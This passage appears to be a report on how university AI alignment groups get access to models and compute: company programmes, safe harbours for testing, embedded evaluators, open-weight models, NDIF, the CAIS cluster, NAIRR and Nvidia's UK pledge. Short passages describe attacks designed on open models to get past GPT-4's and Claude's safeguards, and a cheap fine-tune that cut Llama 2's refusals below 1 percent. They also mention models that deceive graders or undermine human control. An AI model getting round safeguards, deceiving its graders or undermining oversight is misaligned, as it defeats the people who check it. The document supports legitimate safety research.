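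User privacy is a good reason to restrict access to training data and records of real conversations, which may contain personal information. It is a much weaker reason to withhold activations, since researchers can produce them using their own prompts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends crowdsourcing information about how people use models, which could let users volunteer their conversations.

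Companies may also limit access because they fear exposing flaws in their products. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues that this fear is why few companies help outsiders test their systems.

Casper and colleagues think that companies could manage the risk of leaks. An interface could run a researcher's analysis on the real model without letting anyone copy the weights. Auditors could also work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, and sign confidentiality agreements. Employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit them. But Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure. Some combinations of internal values that look harmless would let a user reconstruct the weights. University groups have particular trouble reassuring companies, since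 their students change every few years and need to publish.

### Credits for researchers

The companies' academic programmes mostly offer cheaper use of public models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 of credits, valid for a year. At the earlier price, that pays for 250 hour-long agent tasks, which is less than OpenAI's median researcher uses in half a day.

Getting the credits is also slow. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants then wait another four to six weeks. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* adds that researchers can't take their credits with them if they change universities. The programme could still be valuable to a student with no budget, and OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with few resources.

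A larger OpenAI programme gives 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free use of the company's frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. This could save an alignment group a lot of money on coding and analysis, but the programme is meant to speed up science in general and doesn't give access to the models' internals.

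Anthropic has been more selective. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that has given some safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, when the model was not yet on sale. UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) describes another Anthropic programme, which has offered scientists up to $20,000 in credits but concentrates on biology.

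### Legal protection for testing

Even ordinary black-box research can get a researcher's account suspended. Safety researchers often try to make a model produce harmful material, which companies' terms of service forbid. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. A suspended researcher may also lose access for unrelated projects, so some researchers choose less risky topics or withhold their findings.

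It is hard to know how common this was, because the paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues and withholds most details to protect people's anonymity. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical protections for researchers, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and it couldn't be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Under the technical one, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an independent appeal if it did. Universities could vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data.

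OpenAI extended its existing protections to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI still reported that none of the seven developers it had studied offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). OpenAI has also begun to pay for reports of some safety flaws in its models' behaviour, according to SecurityBrief. But OpenAI still holds participants in its researcher programme to the normal usage policies, and tells those who lose their accounts to appeal through the help centre. This falls short of the independent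 review that Longpre and colleagues wanted. A full safe harbour would make prompting models less risky for a university group, but it wouldn't give the group any new access to them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Specialist evaluators have seen the biggest recent change in access. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early checkpoints since GPT-4, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models in a pilot early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

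In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can remove confidential information.

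That power mattered three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. That compromise is workable for a public risk assessment, but losing most of the best evidence would severely damage a doctoral thesis.

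In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing or use inside the company.

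Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff can question a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and review some of OpenAI's private alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any requests for more access, and pays for the computing, but it doesn't pay Transluce.

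Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask for other redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. That is also the main complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots there but thinks they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

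Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for having evaluators work inside AI developers. Evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. The problems behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a final test couldn't have caught them. If that is right, the most worrying behaviour may occur in models that university groups can't even send prompts to.

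Neither company has named a university among these evaluators. Anthropic's other partners are the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. The closest link to a university alignment group is probably Transluce, a nonprofit that Berkeley's Jacob Steinhardt co-founded. The access went to Transluce, so it doesn't automatically extend to his students. Other academics may have private arrangements, since companies don't announce every collaboration.

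Some obstacles for universities are practical. A professor with classes to teach can't easily spend four months in San Francisco, and students can't build a career on results they aren't allowed to publish. Anthropic also wants evaluators who don't own its shares or depend on it financially, which could exclude professors who have worked there. A university could probably overcome these problems for a small team of full-time staff. But the present agreements are for checking a company's models and safety practices, and an alignment group that wanted to pursue its own theory for three years would need a different kind of agreement.

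The gap could also limit how much research outsiders can do on any topic. *Model access for third-parties* argues that company staff may increasingly work with much better models than outsiders can use. If AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, a university group with plenty of money for agents could still lack access to the best ones.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models give university groups most of the access that companies withhold. Researchers can read and change every activation, fine-tune with any method, and publish the results without asking permission. No company can suspend their access, which is one reason Longpre and colleagues found so much safety testing of Meta's Llama models. The weights stay the same, so another group can repeat the experiment years later, whereas a company may withdraw a closed model at any time.

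Open models lag closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, which is fairly modest. A year-long project will be about an old model by publication, even if it starts with the newest one. A few more months probably make little difference to a study of how models represent truth or why fine-tuning weakens their safeguards.

Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Academics could therefore use white-box methods on a model they controlled and check the result with a few cheap prompts. Attacks are unusually easy to check, though. If researchers find a pattern of activations linked to deception in an open model, they can't look for it in a closed one.

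Findings from open models are least likely to carry over to frontier models when they depend on abilities the open models lack. In 2023, a researcher interviewed by Bucknall and Trager wanted to study how models keep track of what a variable such as x stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them for the mechanism. Open models have improved a lot since then and this obstacle has probably gone, but the same problem could arise with newer abilities.

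Equally capable models from different companies can behave differently because their training data, reward methods and safety training differ. For example, only one of them might learn to deceive its graders. A deployed system also includes filters and monitors that aren't part of the weights. Research on an open model can show that a failure is possible and suggest how to fix it, but it can't establish how often the failure occurs in Claude or ChatGPT.

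Open weights don't necessarily come with training data or checkpoints. The Pythia models' developers released both, but the models are small and old. Groups that want to study the largest open-weight models have trouble getting enough hardware to run them, although the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, lets them examine some of these models remotely.

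## Shared clusters and research infrastructure

If a group that needs 16 GPUs for three weeks a year bought its own, they would sit idle for the other 49 weeks. Sharing avoids most of that waste and spares each group from maintaining the machines. Some shared facilities let researchers study models that are already running, while others lend them GPUs for any experiment they choose.

### Studying a large model from a laptop

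The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau leads at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its GPUs so that researchers elsewhere can study the models' internals. NSF is paying about $9 million for it. Researchers register for a free API key and write their programs with NNsight, a free software library from the same project.

Running a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is expensive for a single group. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, slightly more than ten A100s can hold, so in practice a group would need two machines with eight GPUs each. Renting 16 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $280,000, or two-thirds of Coefficient's two-year grant to Waterloo and Carleton.

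Suppose a researcher wants to know where in the model a lie takes shape. They write two prompts about whether Paris is the capital of France, one asking for the truth and the other telling the model to lie. NNsight turns the researcher's program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's server, which carries them out while the model is working:

1. Process the truthful prompt and save the activations at layer 60 for the last token.
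2. Start processing the prompt that asks for a lie.
3. At layer 60, replace the last token's activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the model finish, and return the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

If the swap turns the lie into the truth, the activations at that point carry information that affects whether the model lies. The researcher can repeat the swap at each of the model's 126 layers to see where it has the most effect.

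Researchers need to download very little data. The activations for one token at one layer are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. Saving every layer for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 4 gigabytes, so it is better to do any averaging on the server and download only the result.

NDIF is much less useful for training. Many users share one copy of a model, so a researcher who changed its weights would change it for everyone else. Full fine-tuning also takes several times as much memory as running the model. Users can study only the models NDIF hosts, which don't include closed ones.

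NDIF is a working example of the kind of interface that Casper and colleagues proposed for closed models. It has an easier job than a company with a closed model would, because a user who reconstructed Llama's weights would gain only what Meta already releases for free.

It is hard to tell how much alignment research has relied on NDIF. NNsight also runs on a group's own GPUs, so a paper that credits NNsight may describe research done without NDIF.

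### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lends researchers GPUs for training models and studying finished ones. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100s, free for machine learning safety research, with a dedicated team to help users. Renting that many GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $4.5 million, though A100s are old enough to rent for less. Some sources give a figure of 80 GPUs instead, which would cut the estimate by about two-thirds.

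CAIS says the machines are connected at 1,600 gigabits a second. A fast connection matters for large training runs because machines training the same model each work on different data and have to combine their gradients after every step. At that speed, the gradients of a model with 7 billion parameters take less than a tenth of a second to send. Many university clusters can't spread a job across machines at all.

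CAIS names 16 academic posts held by researchers it has supported. Twelve are in the United States, and the others are at Cambridge, ETH Zurich, Tübingen and KAIST in South Korea. CAIS also lists about 50 research projects. If all the projects had run at once and shared the cluster equally, each would have had five GPUs around the clock, while the typical academic in the Brown survey had about four for a few days.

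The best-known result is an automated method for getting past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Researchers designed this attack, like others, on open models and then transferred it to closed ones. Another project used 13 measures of ethical behaviour to test whether AI systems deceive, seek power and follow ethical rules in complex environments. A third developed a way to detect whether a model has lied by asking it a fixed set of unrelated questions after the suspected lie and analysing its answers.

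These are useful contributions to alignment research, but the cluster serves a much wider field, including projects on detecting Android malware and finding software flaws. At least eight of the 50 projects list the alignment professors David Bau, David Krueger or Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Another eight or so list Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit CAIS, so its own researchers are also among the main users.

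Some of the work might have happened without the cluster. One project, on a budget of a few hundred dollars, cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 for harmful instructions to below 1 percent. A professor could pay for that out of almost any grant. The case for free GPUs is stronger for projects that train many models, especially since most of the academics in the Brown survey had no budget for renting GPUs.

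It has become difficult for new users to get access to the CAIS cluster. CAIS closed its general application form, which had given priority to professors because capacity was limited. It then accepted new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. That foundation funded 27 safety projects in 2025, so the rule admits a small number of people who already have funding. It probably saves CAIS a lot of work reviewing applications, but a professor whom Schmidt Sciences turns down also can't get access to the cluster.

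### American public computing

The US government's shared machines are open to far more researchers, most of whom don't work on AI safety. American academics can apply for time on research computers across the country through ACCESS, an NSF programme that has served more than 2,000 institutions. According to Allen and Taufer, a researcher can start with a small request that gets quick approval, then compete for a larger allocation that reviewers examine more carefully.

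The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a newer scheme specifically for AI. Government agencies, universities and companies contribute computing, data and models, and researchers apply for a share. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

The NAIRR pilot's first call for applications asked for projects that would advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. But the 35 selected projects covered a wide range of subjects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions research on language model safety, a model for aquatic sciences and the use of AI to identify agricultural pests. Twenty-seven of the projects used NSF-funded systems, and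 eight used Department of Energy systems.

A later call moved further towards using AI for science. In the version that Granted AI reproduces, interpretability, security and trust share one of six focus areas with methods for scientific discovery. The other five include automating experiments, combining AI with simulations, and training students. Alignment professors could still apply, along with researchers in other fields, such as chemists with large datasets.

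The share of NAIRR projects on safety is unclear. By March 2026 the pilot had supported more than 670 research projects and 67 classes, according to a copy of its front page kept by Longterm Wiki, but these totals aren't broken down by subject. If safety's share was about 6 percent, as it was at the three machine learning conferences in 2025, around 40 of the research projects would be on safety. The true number could easily be lower, since so many NAIRR users are scientists applying AI to their own fields. Even 40 projects would be useful to a field with about sixteen university alignment groups by McAleese's count, although most of those projects probably wouldn't be about alignment.

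NSF is now trying to make NAIRR permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's jobs include coordinating the organisations that supply computing, building a single national website for users, and providing training and support (UC San Diego, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

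The award comes to $7 million a year. If the centre spent it all on renting GPUs at $2 an hour, it could keep about 400 running, but its main purpose is to organise and support the use of machines that others provide. Its value to alignment groups therefore depends on how much computing those providers contribute. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (June 2025) warned that NAIRR had not been "fully authorized or appropriated", meaning that Congress had not yet given it full legal backing and funding. The operations centre makes the programme more likely to last but doesn't guarantee money for new hardware.

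NSF has also announced regional computing hubs, which it will set up with state and local governments. The hubs could help professors at universities that have no cluster. However, their stated purpose is scientific discovery with AI, so safety researchers would again be competing with researchers from every other science.

### British public computing

Britain's public supercomputers are large for a country of its size. The main part of its AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Nvidia supplied 5,000 Grace Hopper chips for it, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*. Each chip combines a processor with a GPU similar to an H100. Running all of them for a year would provide about 44 million GPU-hours, nearly 20 times as many as CAIS's 256 A100s would provide.

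Alignment researchers share Isambard-AI with many other users, including companies. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes a startup, Prima Mente, with an allocation to build a model for studying Alzheimer's and other brain diseases.

Even a small share of Isambard-AI would be valuable. One percent is 50 GPUs, worth about $880,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour. That is more than the average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 (roughly $600,000), which also has to cover salaries. It isn't clear how much of the machine's time goes to alignment.

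The Alignment Project also funds compute, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which gives no separate figure for it. If a funded project with an average-sized grant spent a fifth of it on compute, it could rent about seven GPUs for a year. That would nearly double the number a typical academic can use at one time, and the project wouldn't have to give them back after a few days.

### Nvidia's pledge

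In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years, which could provide far more computing for safety research than CAIS does. British cloud companies that partner with Nvidia will supply it from machines in Britain, according to Nvidia's statement as reported by Dina (2026) in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys 25 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,850 GPUs all year. The newest chips cost more to rent, and at $4 an hour the same budget runs about 1,430 GPUs. The table uses the $2 price.

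| Facility | Who can use it | GPUs | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | Safety researchers, with strict limits on new users | 256 | 2.2 million |
| Nvidia's pledge | Mostly the UK safety community, details undecided | about 2,850 | 25 million |
| Isambard-AI | Researchers and companies with an allocation | about 5,000 | 44 million |
| xAI's Colossus, as first built in 2024 | xAI | 100,000 | 876 million |

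The pledge equals about 11 CAIS clusters, or 36 if the CAIS cluster has only 80 GPUs. But it is less than 3 percent of the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI started with in 2024, which xAI has since expanded. The comparison is rough because the GPUs are from different generations, and companies use much of their computing to serve customers.

Twenty-five million GPU-hours a year would be enough for experiments that hardly any university can do now. It would cover about 170 reinforcement learning runs on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which take about 147,000 GPU-hours each. The comparison of six training runs that use the larger Pythia model would take about 40,000 GPU-hours, which is more than a year on four H100s but about 0.2 percent of the annual supply.

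None of this was under contract when Nvidia announced it. The company still had to choose the cloud providers and agree on the technical design and commercial terms. As Dina points out, Nvidia valued the donation at $250 million, but no one has agreed to pay that price. If the valuation uses high list prices, researchers will get fewer GPU-hours than the table suggests.

Nvidia also left open how to divide the computing. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that most of it will go to the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and the new BOLD and SOFAIR laboratories. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that the size of that portion was not yet public. A week after the announcement, Carrillo found that Imperial had not said which projects or departments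 would benefit. For alignment groups, it matters more who counts as the wider community, since it could include nonprofits, companies and the AI Security Institute as well as universities.

The subject matter is narrower than the headline suggests. Nvidia wants the research to cover secure agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats. Imperial will work on safety engineering and robotics. A group studying how to keep agents under human control would fit well, but one that wants to retrain models to find out where deception comes from might have trouble if Nvidia applies its description strictly.

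The work is also supposed to use Nvidia's OpenShell, which is software for running agents, and its reference design, Sentry. This could save researchers from building their own test environment. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in people trusting these products, and a researcher might find a serious flaw in one of them, so the final terms should protect the right to publish without Nvidia's approval.

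### Queues, engineers and who gets in

Shared machines save money only if they are busy, but busy machines mean long waits. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of time the machine is in use. If jobs last a day on average, the wait is four days when the machine is busy 80 percent of the time, and 19 days at 95 percent. A cluster with hundreds of GPUs has much shorter waits than this, but they rise steeply in the same way as it fills up. Commercial clouds have queues too when chips are scarce, but a group with money can usually pay for faster access.

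Queues do the most harm to trial-and-error research. If each attempt takes six hours to run after a two-day wait, a student can make about 13 attempts in a month, compared with 120 on the same GPUs without a queue. This may be why a group would prefer four GPUs of its own to occasional use of 64, even if the larger machine would provide more total GPU-hours.

Allocations also end before students finish their doctorates. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and Allen and Taufer say both ACCESS and NAIRR are in transition. A student who began in autumn 2026 will probably need computing until 2031. NSF may well replace ACCESS without a break, but the student could still have to move data to another system and rewrite code for different hardware. The five years of computing from Nvidia would cover the whole doctorate if it becomes available soon.

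Free GPUs are also less useful to a group that has nobody to run large experiments on them. Training across dozens of machines requires someone who can divide the model among them, restart it after a failure and work out why it has slowed down. CAIS's support team helps with this, and the NAIRR centre plans to provide support and training. Nvidia's pledge covers only computing, so somebody else would have to pay any engineers the research needed. Ten engineers at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or 4 percent of the value of the computing. Funding them looks like a good opportunity for a philanthropist or the British government, because a small amount of money could make a much larger donation more useful.

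Most of these facilities depend on Nvidia in some way. CAIS's cluster and Isambard-AI both use its chips, as do most university clusters, so academics would have had little choice of hardware anyway. Relying on Nvidia for donated computing time is riskier than buying its chips, because a university can keep using GPUs it has bought even if the company changes its priorities.

Access to the American national machines is also concentrated. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the official category for those that do the most research, made up about 71 percent of users and used about three-quarters of the computing time, so the average R1 user had only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the number of users at R1 universities, which naturally have more people who need the machines.

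As with NSF grants, this matters most for someone trying to start an alignment group outside the leading universities. Even R1 universities can lack good resources. In states that receive little federal research money, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million in other states. Allen and Taufer point out that researchers in the less-funded states may find it easier to join a large project than to lead one, because leading often takes equipment and administrative staff that their universities don't yet have.
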